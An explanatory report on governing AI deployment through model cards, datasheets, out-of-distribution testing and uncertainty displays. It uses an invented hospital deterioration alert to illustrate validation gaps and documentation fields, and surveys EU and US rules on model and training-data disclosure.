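# Model Documentation, Out-of-Distribution Red-Teaming and Uncertainty Dashboards in the Governance of AI Deployment

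## The three tools and the decision they serve

Organisations that deploy AI often rely on systems that others built from data the organisations have never seen. Three tools are supposed to help them judge such a system. Documentation records what the system is for and what data went into it. Out-of-distribution red-teaming is a search for failures under conditions the builders did not prepare the system for, ideally by people from outside the organisation that built it. An uncertainty dashboard shows decision makers how uncertain the system's outputs are and when to disregard them.

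All three tools produce information, which can prevent harm only if someone acts on it. Most questions worth asking about the tools therefore concern whether they change that person's decisions. This person, the *leader*, has authority to approve, limit or stop a deployment, or to act on a system's outputs for an organisation. The *developer* is the organisation that builds or trains a model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, bank or ministry.

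### How a model learns

In an invented example, a company builds an alert that warns nurses when a patient on a ward is about to deteriorate, meaning become suddenly and dangerously worse. The company starts with the records of past patients at Hospital A. Each record shows what staff measured (pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level, blood tests) and whether the patient then deteriorated.

The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. At first those numbers are arbitrary and the formula's guesses are useless. A training program runs the records through the formula, compares each guess with the recorded outcome, and adjusts the numbers to shrink the error. After many rounds, patients who resemble those who later deteriorated get high scores. The company then picks a cut-off, and any score above it sets off the alert. A lower cut-off catches more of the patients in danger but also produces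 more false alarms.

The finished formula contains whatever regularities in Hospital A's records helped to reduce the error, with no account of sepsis or heart failure. Some of those regularities may have little to do with illness. Suppose nurses at Hospital A order a certain blood test mostly when they are already worried about a patient. The formula will then raise the score of any patient who has had the test, even in a hospital where every patient gets it on admission.

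The large language models behind chat assistants learn by the same kind of repeated correction on a vastly larger scale. They first learn to predict the next piece of a text, and further training then steers their answers. Smith and Luka (2026), in *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, a playbook for managers, distinguish the model, which is the trained component, from the system, which is the whole application, including its prompts, data pipelines, interface and safeguards. One model can power many systems. They use "agent" to mean a system that takes actions for a user, such as sending emails. In the hospital alert, the formula is the model, while the system also includes the feed from the patient records, the cut-off and the message on the nurse's screen.

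### What a test result covers

Developers test a model on records they kept out of training because, as *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns, a model often looks excellent on the data used to build it and much worse on separate data, even when both come from the same population. The company tested its alert properly, on held-back records from Hospital A, where 10% of patients deteriorate. The alert caught 80% of the patients who deteriorated (its sensitivity) and correctly left 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

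Both percentages are averages over particular patients. A random sample of Hospital A's records can represent the rest of Hospital A's patients in the same period, and ordinary statistics can estimate how far off it is likely to be. That reasoning doesn't extend to patients elsewhere. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give three reasons to expect a different result in a new place: patients differ between hospitals, even those with the same admission criteria; measurements differ because equipment, definitions and test-ordering habits vary; and both patients and measurements change over time. They also note that a successful alert makes its own predictions wrong, because nurses step in and prevent the deterioration it predicted.

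This problem is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. There are several kinds, with different effects. An *out-of-distribution input* is a single case unlike those the model was trained on. Either can occur without the other. For example, a hospital may treat only kinds of patients found in the training records, but in different proportions. It may also admit one patient with a condition absent from those records while its overall mix of patients stays the same.

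*An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) adopts the term "validation gap" for the difference between the setting where a model was tested and the setting where someone intends to use it. A buyer needs to know about this gap, but a developer can honestly report excellent test results without addressing it.

*Validation* is a check, by people who did not build the model, that it suits its intended use. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adopts an international standard's definition, which requires objective evidence of fitness for a specific application. Machine-learning engineers use the word more loosely, often calling the data on which they tune a model a "validation set". The EU's AI Act follows their usage. Its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, reserve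 "testing data" for the independent evaluation. So a salesperson who describes an alert as validated might mean that engineers tuned it on spare records, that it did well on Hospital A's held-back patients, or that an outside team tried it in several other hospitals. Only the last would help another hospital much in judging whether the alert would work there.

Testing is still useful. Van Calster and colleagues regard any single outside test as "only a snapshot". They grant that good, consistent results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring, but still no guarantee for the next one. Their advice is to validate a model locally before using it and to consider monitoring it afterwards.

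### Who decides

Hospital B, where 2% of patients deteriorate, is deciding whether to buy the alert. Several parties have some say in the matter.

The developer decides what the product is for. The AI Act's nearest term for the developer is "provider", which also covers a firm that commissions a system from someone else and sells it under its own name. According to the European Commission page, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, technical documents, promotional materials and sales statements. A brochure that lists more uses than the manual can therefore broaden the intended purpose.

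A regulator sets conditions for sale and can force a product off the market, but the hospital normally decides whether a given ward should have the alert. European law will also put duties on the hospital if the alert falls into the AI Act's "high-risk" class. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of such systems must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. These duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the high-risk rules for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028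 for AI inside regulated products.

American guidance is voluntary, but it puts the decision on named people more directly. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a framework now under revision, makes an organisation's executives responsible for decisions about the risks of deployment. It describes an early "go/no-go" decision, made once the organisation understands the context of use. It also calls for evidence of performance in conditions similar to those of the deployment, and for a written account of how far results generalise beyond the conditions of development. NIST's *Manage*, a companion guide, adds a formal judgment on whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead, with its risks weighed against its benefits.

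At Hospital B, the medical director makes this judgment and can approve the alert, restrict it to certain wards or refuse it. The director did not build the alert, has never seen Hospital A's records and probably could not interpret the formula if the company shared it. The director will therefore know about the alert only through other people's documents, tests and displays.

### From document to decision

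The *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats accountability as a chain in which documentation and access to the system should support independent evaluation, including red-teaming and audits, and evaluation should lead to consequences. NTIA expects these consequences to come mostly from outside the deploying organisation. Its *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024) lists liability, regulatory enforcement and market initiatives.

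The chain is shorter inside a single organisation. A developer writes down what the model is for, a tester checks it under different conditions, and a display shows the result to someone with authority, who acts on it or does not. The process can fail at any of these steps, and doing a later step well seldom makes up for an earlier failure.

Documentation comes in three standard forms. A *model card* is a structured document that states a model's purpose, performance and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format for readers including organisations deciding whether to adopt a technology. A *datasheet* states a dataset's origin, contents and suitable uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. A *system card* covers a whole product built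 on a model, including its safeguards and safety tests. Any of these documents may contain a *caveat*, a stated condition under which an output should not be relied on. For example, the card for the alert might warn against using it on children.

Documentation can fail because the developer leaves out awkward facts, describes the intended use so broadly that it rules nothing out, or revises the model without updating the card. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) points out that when every developer reports differently, readers struggle to tell whether a gap reflects concealment or ignorance. Even a complete document is a set of claims by an interested party. Gebru and colleagues state that they do not intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

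Somebody therefore needs to check. A *sampled test* uses cases drawn from a defined population, such as every adult admitted to Hospital B last year, and lets testers estimate a failure rate. *Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. A red team might test the alert on records from dialysis patients, or on readings from a sensor that has slipped off, and discover in an afternoon a fault that a sampled test could easily miss. Red-teaming can't provide a failure rate, because the team looks for failures deliberately and the number it finds doesn't show how common they are on the wards. A hospital that wants to know both what can go wrong and how often needs both methods.

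Testing fails when the new conditions are too much like the old ones, when the testers depend on the developer for access and pay, or when there are too few cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group, and a hospital where few patients deteriorate will take a long time to collect them. An independent reviewer who has enough evidence can offer *assurance*, a stated conclusion that a claim meets a criterion, which comes in stronger and weaker levels. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) uses "AI assurance" more broadly, for the whole practice of audits, assessments and certifications.

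Readers of a dashboard can easily confuse two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about a single patient, and a nurse needs to know it. An alert might flag a patient as likely to deteriorate and attach 30% to that prediction. This is the system's *confidence*, the probability it attaches to its output being right. It is useful only if the system has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among many patients flagged at 30%, about 30 in every 100 should deteriorate. The second kind is about the alert as a whole, and whether its figures from Hospital A hold at Hospital B. The medical director mainly needs to know this, and a dashboard full of precise patient scores can seem to answer the question without doing so. Displays can also omit warnings. A caveat on page nine of a test report may never reach the slide the director sees, and a model can attach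 high confidence to a patient unlike any in its training records without the screen showing that the patient is unfamiliar.

The last step is a human decision. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, written for American defence and intelligence agencies, frames the leader's problem as "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" Confidence here means the leader's trust, not the probability on the screen. The Commission notes that people are prone to both over-trusting and under-trusting machines, so more information will not reliably improve a decision. Sometimes it cannot affect the decision at all. The hospital may have signed the contract before the test results came in, the person who reads the dashboard may have no power to switch the alert off, or nobody may have settled beforehand what result would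 be bad enough to refuse the system, in which case almost any result can pass.

The tools have not necessarily failed if the medical director sees all the evidence and still buys the alert, since the evidence may have been good. They mattered if the same director would have made a different decision without them. They might lead the director to refuse the alert, but they might also lead the director to start with a single ward, insist on a trial with Hospital B's own patients, or write a right to stop into the contract.

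## Documenting a model's purpose, performance and limits

The medical director at Hospital B will probably first learn about the alert from its developer's documentation. Good documentation could help the director rule out the alert, or work out what to test before buying it, without seeing the formula. Poor documentation can be just as long without helping with either decision.

### From model cards to system cards

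Mitchell and colleagues gave their model card nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that might change a model's performance, such as a person's age or the camera that took a photograph, and the quantitative analyses give results separately for each factor. They wanted to show for whom a model works and in what conditions, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

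*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how model cards spread. Their inventors had worked at Google, and after they moved to Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, the site built model cards into its pages.

IBM's FactSheet, a competitor to the model card, covers the whole system rather than the model alone. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared the two with a third format and found that only the FactSheet dealt with keeping a product accurate after release. Makers of chat assistants also had reason to document the whole product, because its behaviour depends heavily on the filters and instructions around the model. In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 that described the dangers outside experts had found by probing the model,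 as well as the safeguards OpenAI then added.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) recommends that developers record which safeguards they considered and why they chose some over others, and that they publish much of this in documents such as system cards. A buyer could then see which risks the developer had decided to accept.

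### What each field should contain

Templates divide the material differently, but ten fields cover most of what a leader needs. The sample entries here are for the invented hospital alert.

| Field | Question it answers | Empty entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What job did the developer build and test it for? | "Supports clinical decisions." | "Prompts a ward nurse to reassess an adult who may deteriorate within 24 hours." |
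| Excluded uses | Where should nobody use it? | "Does not replace clinical judgment." | "Do not use in intensive care, for children, or as a reason to check a patient less often." |
| Users and affected people | Who acts on it, and who suffers from its mistakes? | "Healthcare professionals." | "Ward nurses act on it. Patients it misses may get help late if staff have come to rely on it." |
| Version | Does this document describe the product on offer? | "Latest version." | "Model 2.1, March 2026. Document revision 3, which corrects the surgical results." |
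| Inputs and outputs | What data does it need, and what does its number mean? | "Uses routine patient data." | "Needs pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level from the past four hours. Gives an estimated probability of deterioration." |
| Test results by subgroup and setting | For whom does it work, and where? | "89% accurate." | "Hospital A only: caught 320 of 400 patients who deteriorated, including 16 of 20 on surgical wards." |
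| Decision threshold | What score sets it off, and at what cost? | "Optimised cut-off." | "At 20%, it flagged 170 of every 1,000 patients at Hospital A. Of those, 80 deteriorated." |
| Known failures | How has it gone wrong so far? | "Errors may occur." | "The score rises when staff order a lactate blood test, whatever the result." |
| Monitoring plan | How will anyone notice that it has got worse? | "We monitor performance continuously." | "Compare alerts with outcomes every month. Suspend the alert if it catches fewer than 70% over six months." |
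| Responsible person | Who answers questions, and who can stop it? | "Contact support." | "Developer: head of clinical safety, with a direct number. Hospital: the medical director can suspend it." |

Listing an excluded use is informative only if a buyer might otherwise have tried it. A developer loses no sales by warning hospitals not to replace their doctors with an alert, since few plan to, but it might lose one by warning against use in intensive care. In the draft NIST standard *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) treat a stated exclusion as a safety measure in itself, because it can prevent accidental misuse. They also suggest matching the intended use to the test evidence, so a developer that has tested its alert only on adult wards would list only adult wards as the intended use.

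The table's 89% accuracy figure is correct. Of every 1,000 patients at Hospital A, 100 deteriorate, and the alert goes off for 80 of them. It also correctly stays silent for 810 of the other 900, so it is correct for 890 patients in total. But an alert that never went off would be correct for all 900 patients who stay well, making it 90% accurate.

Counts matter as well as percentages. Both 320 out of 400 and 16 out of 20 are 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, runs from 76% to 84% for the larger group and from 58% to 92% for the smaller one. Twenty patients are too few to show that the alert works as well on surgical wards as elsewhere. Amironesei and Dunietz include an optional field for such intervals, so that readers can tell whether a performance claim is stable enough to support a deployment decision.

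The choice of threshold affects staffing. Suppose a cut-off of 10% would catch 90 of the 100 patients at Hospital A instead of 80, but raise false alarms from 90 to 225. Ten more patients would get early attention, and nurses would have to answer 135 more false alarms. A director who sees both sets of figures can ask whether the wards have enough nurses. If the threshold entry is just "optimised cut-off", the developer has already made that trade-off, using data from another hospital's patients. Mitchell and colleagues asked for the threshold, and the reason for choosing it, in their original card.

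Monitoring plans seem rare. Puhlfürß and colleagues read ten published model cards, and none explained how the developer would keep checking accuracy. The sample is small, but they chose half of it from cards that earlier studies had praised.

A developer can't complete the last field alone, because the person with authority to stop the alert works for the hospital. If nobody at Hospital B adds a name, nurses who stop trusting the alert won't know whom to ask to stop it.

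### The purpose and limits entries for the hospital alert

A table cell is too short for the two entries that matter most to the director. In full, they might read as follows.

> The alert prompts ward nurses to reassess adult patients who may deteriorate within 24 hours. A nurse who receives it should examine the patient and decide whether to call a doctor. Nurses should still carry out all scheduled checks. We built and tested the alert for general medical and surgical wards. We have tested it at only one hospital, where 10% of patients deteriorated, and do not know how well it works elsewhere. Where deterioration is rarer, we expect false alarms to make up a larger share of alerts. The alert missed 20 of every 100 patients who deteriorated, so a patient without an alert may still be in danger. It is not for use with children or in intensive care, because our training records included neither.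 The score rises when staff order a lactate test, which at Hospital A they did mainly for patients who already worried them. If a hospital gives everyone this test on admission, we must adjust the alert before the hospital switches it on. When recent readings are missing, the screen shows a dash, which does not mean low risk.

The director can act on this without understanding the formula. The warning about false alarms applies because only 2% of patients at Hospital B deteriorate. Someone can find out in an afternoon whether the admissions team orders lactate tests for everyone. The entry gives the director grounds to insist on a local trial, though it doesn't show whether the alert would work at Hospital B.

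### Four official templates

Public bodies have produced several templates of their own, for different readers.

| Template | What it covers | Main readers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft standard | A model or a dataset | The public | Voluntary draft |
| Annex IV of the EU's AI Act | A high-risk system | Regulators and official assessors | Not yet in force |
| Model Documentation Form | A general-purpose model | Companies building on the model, and authorities | In use under a voluntary code |
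| 31 "source attributes" of the US rule HTI-1 | A predictive tool in certified health software | Hospitals and clinicians | Repealed |

NIST's template for documenting models has become less demanding. Its September 2025 outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets*, advised developers to fill in eight fields for a model: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. The July 2026 draft by Amironesei and Dunietz keeps all eight but requires only identity. It recommends governance and makes the rest, including intended use and evaluation, optional.

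A fuller version, the "default profile", upgrades information on intended use and evaluation to recommended. A developer can still claim to conform to it with little more than a description, a document version number and the licence terms. Amironesei and Dunietz argue that the base template is loose because it has to suit every kind of organisation. Anyone may write a stricter profile for a particular field, so a hospital association could make test results compulsory for its members' suppliers.

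The draft also has no obvious place for the cut-off that decides how often a nurse hears an alarm, because it defines a model as the architecture and its learned numbers, which leaves out anything that processes the output afterwards. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center, an advocacy group, had asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems. NIST left the subject to future work because it considers the practice less mature. Comments on the draft closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST has said the next revision may be final. NIST will then submit it to an industry-led standards committee.

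Annex IV is the most demanding of the four. It requires the system's intended purpose and version, its accuracy for the specific groups it is meant for, foreseeable unintended outcomes, a plan for monitoring after sale, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. But the developer prepares this file for the authorities, and the buyer gets separate instructions for use.

The Model Documentation Form is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many purposes. Chae and colleagues describe it as the code's equivalent of a model card. The form covers training data and its origins, capabilities and limitations, copyright, and intended uses and restrictions.

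The HTI-1 attributes came closest to what Hospital B needs. In its guide, ONC (2024), the US government's health-technology office, sorted the 31 attributes under nine headings, from the tool's output and purpose to its updating schedule. They included how relevant the training data was to the setting where staff would use the tool, who ran the external test, and any studies of whether the tool had reduced deaths or shortened hospital stays. Performance and fairness each had three entries, for data from the original source, data from elsewhere and the hospital's own data. None of the 31 specifically covered the cut-off.

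The rule had limited reach even before its repeal. Only developers of certified health software had to provide the information, and only for tools they supplied as part of that software. A hospital that bought its alert from another company had no right under the rule to the 31 answers. ONC had no test for compliance, and developers only attested that they met the requirement. The office said explicitly that it was not approving the tools or guaranteeing their quality.

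### Which duties apply now

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to document their models. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to Chae and colleagues. Providers of these models must give information to companies that build them into their own systems, and can meet that duty by following the code of practice. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt if the developer publishes their weights and information on their architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, the 2026 amendments kept 2 August 2026 as the date on which the EU's AI Office was to take up its full enforcement role.

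The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), delayed the high-risk rules. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These sections include the duty to prepare an Annex IV file, which therefore starts only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the technical standards before the rules that depend on them apply. The amendments also added bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* reports.

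A company that sells a general-purpose language model in Europe must already provide documentation to the firms that build on it. The high-risk rules do not yet require a company that sells a hospital-ward alert to give its buyers any documentation, although medical-device law may impose its own requirements.

In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to obtain from vendors of large language models an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to give feedback, and a model, system or data card. Any other buyer can require the same things in a contract.

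### Detail, readability and secrecy

A card with results for every subgroup in every setting would soon be too long for a director to read. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest separate versions for different audiences, or a layered document in which readers open only the parts they need. They concede that extra versions take more work to maintain, and that more thorough documents are harder to keep current. Template designers face a similar problem. Puhlfürß and colleagues note that practitioners accept simple formats more readily, but that these formats can leave out important details. Chae and colleagues warn against asking developers to disclose too many items, yet their template has nine sections and dozens of checkboxes. For the alert, the purpose and limits entries could fill the first page, with the tables on later pages.

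Some facts should stay out of public documents. Details of training data can expose the people in it. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that test results that help a buyer judge a model can also help an attacker. Barrett and colleagues accept leaving security vulnerabilities out of public material, especially if auditors can see them. ONC let developers omit code, tuning and the selection of individual variables from the public summaries of their risk management.

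These exceptions give a developer little excuse to be vague about purpose and limits. Nothing in the alert's two entries would help a rival copy the formula. Amironesei and Dunietz expect documents for customers and regulators to be fuller than published ones, so Hospital B may be able to see more than the public does. The director should ask for the fuller version and sign a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

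### Why one document cannot cover every use

The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose learned numbers anyone can download, run and alter, doesn't have even the rough idea of customers' uses that the company behind the alert has. Suppose the company downloads such a language model, trains it further on nursing notes and uses it to write a one-line reason under each alert. The original model card would have no results for nursing notes. It might report that the model refused 95% of harmful requests, but the extra training might have changed that rate.

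Chae and colleagues argue in their position paper that the safety properties described in a model card belong to one specific release and do not automatically carry over to models others derive from it. Documents also go missing or out of date as people alter and republish models. Many models are trained partly on the outputs of other models, and few cards disclose this in any standard way, so a user can't tell whether a behavior such as refusing certain questions came from the developer or from someone else's model.

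The study also examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 had fields that the study counted as safety-specific, but only 106 referred to an acceptable-use policy, a list of what users may not do with the model. Popular models were no better documented than others. The figure of 376 is probably too high, since the analysis relied on keywords that included "capabilities" and "availability", which can appear in a card with no safety information.

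The proposed remedy combines three documents. A "safety card" would record which other models influenced a model, how its developer trained it to behave and how it responded to realistic misuse. A standard acceptable-use policy would list forbidden uses, and the licence would make that policy binding. The licence matters because common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant broad rights without restrictions on use, and so can override prohibitions listed in a separate document.

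Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone. They answer that the readers in this case are technically capable, which may be true of engineers but not of most medical directors. They also address the worry that developers will flatter their own models, arguing that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when three documents have to agree. But the same developer writes or chooses all three, so they could agree and still be misleading. The outside audits they also suggest are a better answer. They acknowledge that researchers have yet to measure whether such a package reduces misuse.

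Even if it did, someone would still have to document each new use, most naturally whoever alters the model or moves it to a new setting. The HTI-1 rule provided for this by requiring certified software to let authorised hospital users add to and change the developer's entries, including the results from local data. In the alert's document, the developer would fill in the figures from Hospital A, and the line for Hospital B would stay blank until someone there had run a test.

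## Documenting the training data

A proper test at Hospital B would take months. The director can find out much sooner where the alert is likely to go wrong by reading a description of the training data, because the formula learned only from Hospital A's patients and their *labels*. A label is the answer a model learns to predict, here whether a patient deteriorated.

The datasheet is the standard form for documenting training data. Gebru and colleagues ask who made the dataset and why, what period it covers, and whether it is a sample of a larger set and, if so, how anyone checked that it was representative. They also ask what is missing from individual records, where the labels came from and whether anyone verified them, what errors or duplicates remain, and what the creators removed. Other questions cover the consent of the people in the data and any licences on outside material. Creators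 should read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change the plan.

Some answers in a datasheet let readers predict a particular failure. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text that a developer has reduced to a "bag of words", which keeps the words but discards their order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" become identical, so the data is useless for any task that depends on word order. They also cite a test of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender. The programs were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. A datasheet should give the share of each subgroup it identifies, so a buyer who read that few of the training photographs showed darker-skinned women would know to ask for the results for that group.

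A buyer is least likely to find out how a dataset's creators collected and processed the data. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the documentation of public datasets was least complete on these topics and most complete on uses.

### The data entry for the hospital alert

The company's entry might read as follows.

> The data covers 40,000 ward stays by adults at Hospital A, a large city teaching hospital, from January 2021 to December 2023. We left out stays shorter than 24 hours. Patients over 85 account for 1% of stays. We used 36,000 stays to train the formula and 4,000 to test it. We divided the data by stay and did not check whether the same patient appears in both groups. We counted a patient as having deteriorated if the hospital billed for resuscitation, emergency ventilation or an unplanned move to intensive care. The billing codes give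 the day but not the hour, and no clinician checked them against the notes. Hospital A removed names and supplied the records under an agreement that lets us build and sell this alert.

The labels are the biggest worry, because the company wanted to predict deterioration but trained the formula to predict a bill for intensive care. Patients who got worse but recovered on the ward were labeled as not having deteriorated, and so were frail patients who died there after doctors had decided against intensive care. The formula has therefore learned to give low scores to patients like these. If Hospital B has few intensive-care beds and treats more of its sickest patients on the ward, the alert may miss some of the people who most need a nurse. As Gebru and colleagues note, a datasheet can contain enough information to show that a dataset doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

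The definition also affects the comparison between the two hospitals. Hospital A's 10% is based on billed interventions. If Hospital B's 2% is based on another source, such as nurses' incident reports, part of the gap may come from how the cases were counted. Someone should recount Hospital B's cases with Hospital A's codes before the director uses either figure to predict false alarms.

The missing hour also matters because the company can't tell which readings from the day of a patient's collapse came before it. Some of the alert's successes in the test may rest on readings that staff took when they were already at the bedside. An alert that relied on such readings would score well but give nurses little warning.

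Leaving out short stays removed every patient who arrived on a ward in the evening and went to intensive care overnight, so Hospital B should treat the alert as untested for a patient's first day. It should be almost as cautious about its oldest patients, because the test probably included about 40 patients over 85 (1% of stays), of whom perhaps four deteriorated.

The training and test data may also overlap. A patient with a chronic illness may come in several times, with much the same readings and the same outcome. If one stay is in the training data and another is in the test data, the test result partly reflects what the formula learned from that same patient. Suppose 100 of the 400 patients who deteriorated in the test also had a stay in the training data, and the alert caught 95 of them. Since it caught 320 in total, it caught 225 of the other 300, or 75%, compared with 80% overall.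 Nearly every patient at Hospital B will be new to the formula, so 75% would be the fairer figure. The company can easily rerun the test without the returning patients, and the director should ask it to.

The lactate test is a habit of Hospital A's staff that somebody happened to notice. The company had no easy way to find other such habits because it had records from only one hospital.

The legal basis for using the training data is an agreement with Hospital A that doesn't cover Hospital B's patients. The director should therefore ask whether the company intends to retrain the formula on their records and, if so, with what permission. The director should also ask what happens to the alert if Hospital A ends the agreement.

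Buyers can turn answers like these into contract terms. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) studied 20 model cards and datasheets, chosen as good examples, and found a significant amount of material that engineers could restate as requirements. One requirement might be that the alert shows no score during a patient's first 24 hours on a ward. The director can't learn from the entry how much worse the alert would perform at Hospital B, but can use it to decide which patients to include in a test.

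### When the training data is the web

A patient team could read 40,000 hospital records, but some language models are trained on far more text than any team could read. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for one of the company's language models. A token is a word or part of a word, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 57,000 years to finish 10 trillion tokens. The model's training data also includes over a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

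Nobody can write a datasheet entry for each item in such a collection, or ask each author for consent. Nobody labels the text for the first stage of training either, because the model is trained to predict the next word and the text already contains it. A false statement on a popular website therefore serves as a training example just as a true one does.

Developers can still describe how they built the collection. They can name their crawlers (the programs that follow links and copy web pages) and explain what their filters remove. They can also estimate how much of the text is in Polish or about medicine, either by measuring parts of the collection with software or by having people read a random sample. Deployers need this information. If the alert's company wants a language model to write the one-line reason under each alert, it should know whether the training data included clinical notes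 and in which languages. It should also ask whether the data included the public medical exam questions that many developers use as tests, because if it did, a high score might reflect memory.

### The EU summary and California's AB 2013

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, which Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) sets out.

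| | EU public summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source ones | Developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use, with a few security, aviation and defence exemptions |
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each medium | Number of data points, with ranges allowed |
| Sources | Names of large public datasets, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by size of content | Sources or owners of the datasets |
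| Licensed and private data | Whether the provider has licences from rights holders; names of other private datasets only if publicly known | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| Personal data | Whether the provider used data from its users, and from which products | Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used any |
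| Dates | Latest collection date, and the period of web crawling | When the developer collected the data and first used it |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal material | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

The Commission designed its template largely for people with rights to enforce, such as authors whose books a developer may have copied. It also expects companies that build on a model to use the summary to judge how diverse the training data is. They will learn little from it, because the middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens and the template does not ask for the proportions of different sources.

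Neither law would require the company behind the alert to publish anything about Hospital A's records, because the alert is not a general-purpose or generative model, so Hospital B itself has to ask for the data entry.

Developers were slow to comply in Europe. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked in January 2026 for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft's answer in that document to whether it had used public data was that it follows the laws on personal information.

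More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026, researchers in Dublin had found 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its dated versions. By early December the count had reached 80, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed another 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none.

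OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated 2 September, has the same gaps. It describes types of site, such as academic repositories and government resources, where the template calls for web domains. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, again with no version. The template's question about licensing deals has boxes for yes and no, but OpenAI added a third, "Other", and ticked that. The cut-off date is also vague, as the summary states only that "some data" dates from no later than 6 August 2026.

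The EU's AI Office has been able to act on such gaps since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether a model learned from a particular book. Its best-known requests so far concern subjects other than training data. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) describes formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their security practices, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, lists external evaluation and the monitoring of use as further subjects. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the office is also investigating compliance with the summary rule.

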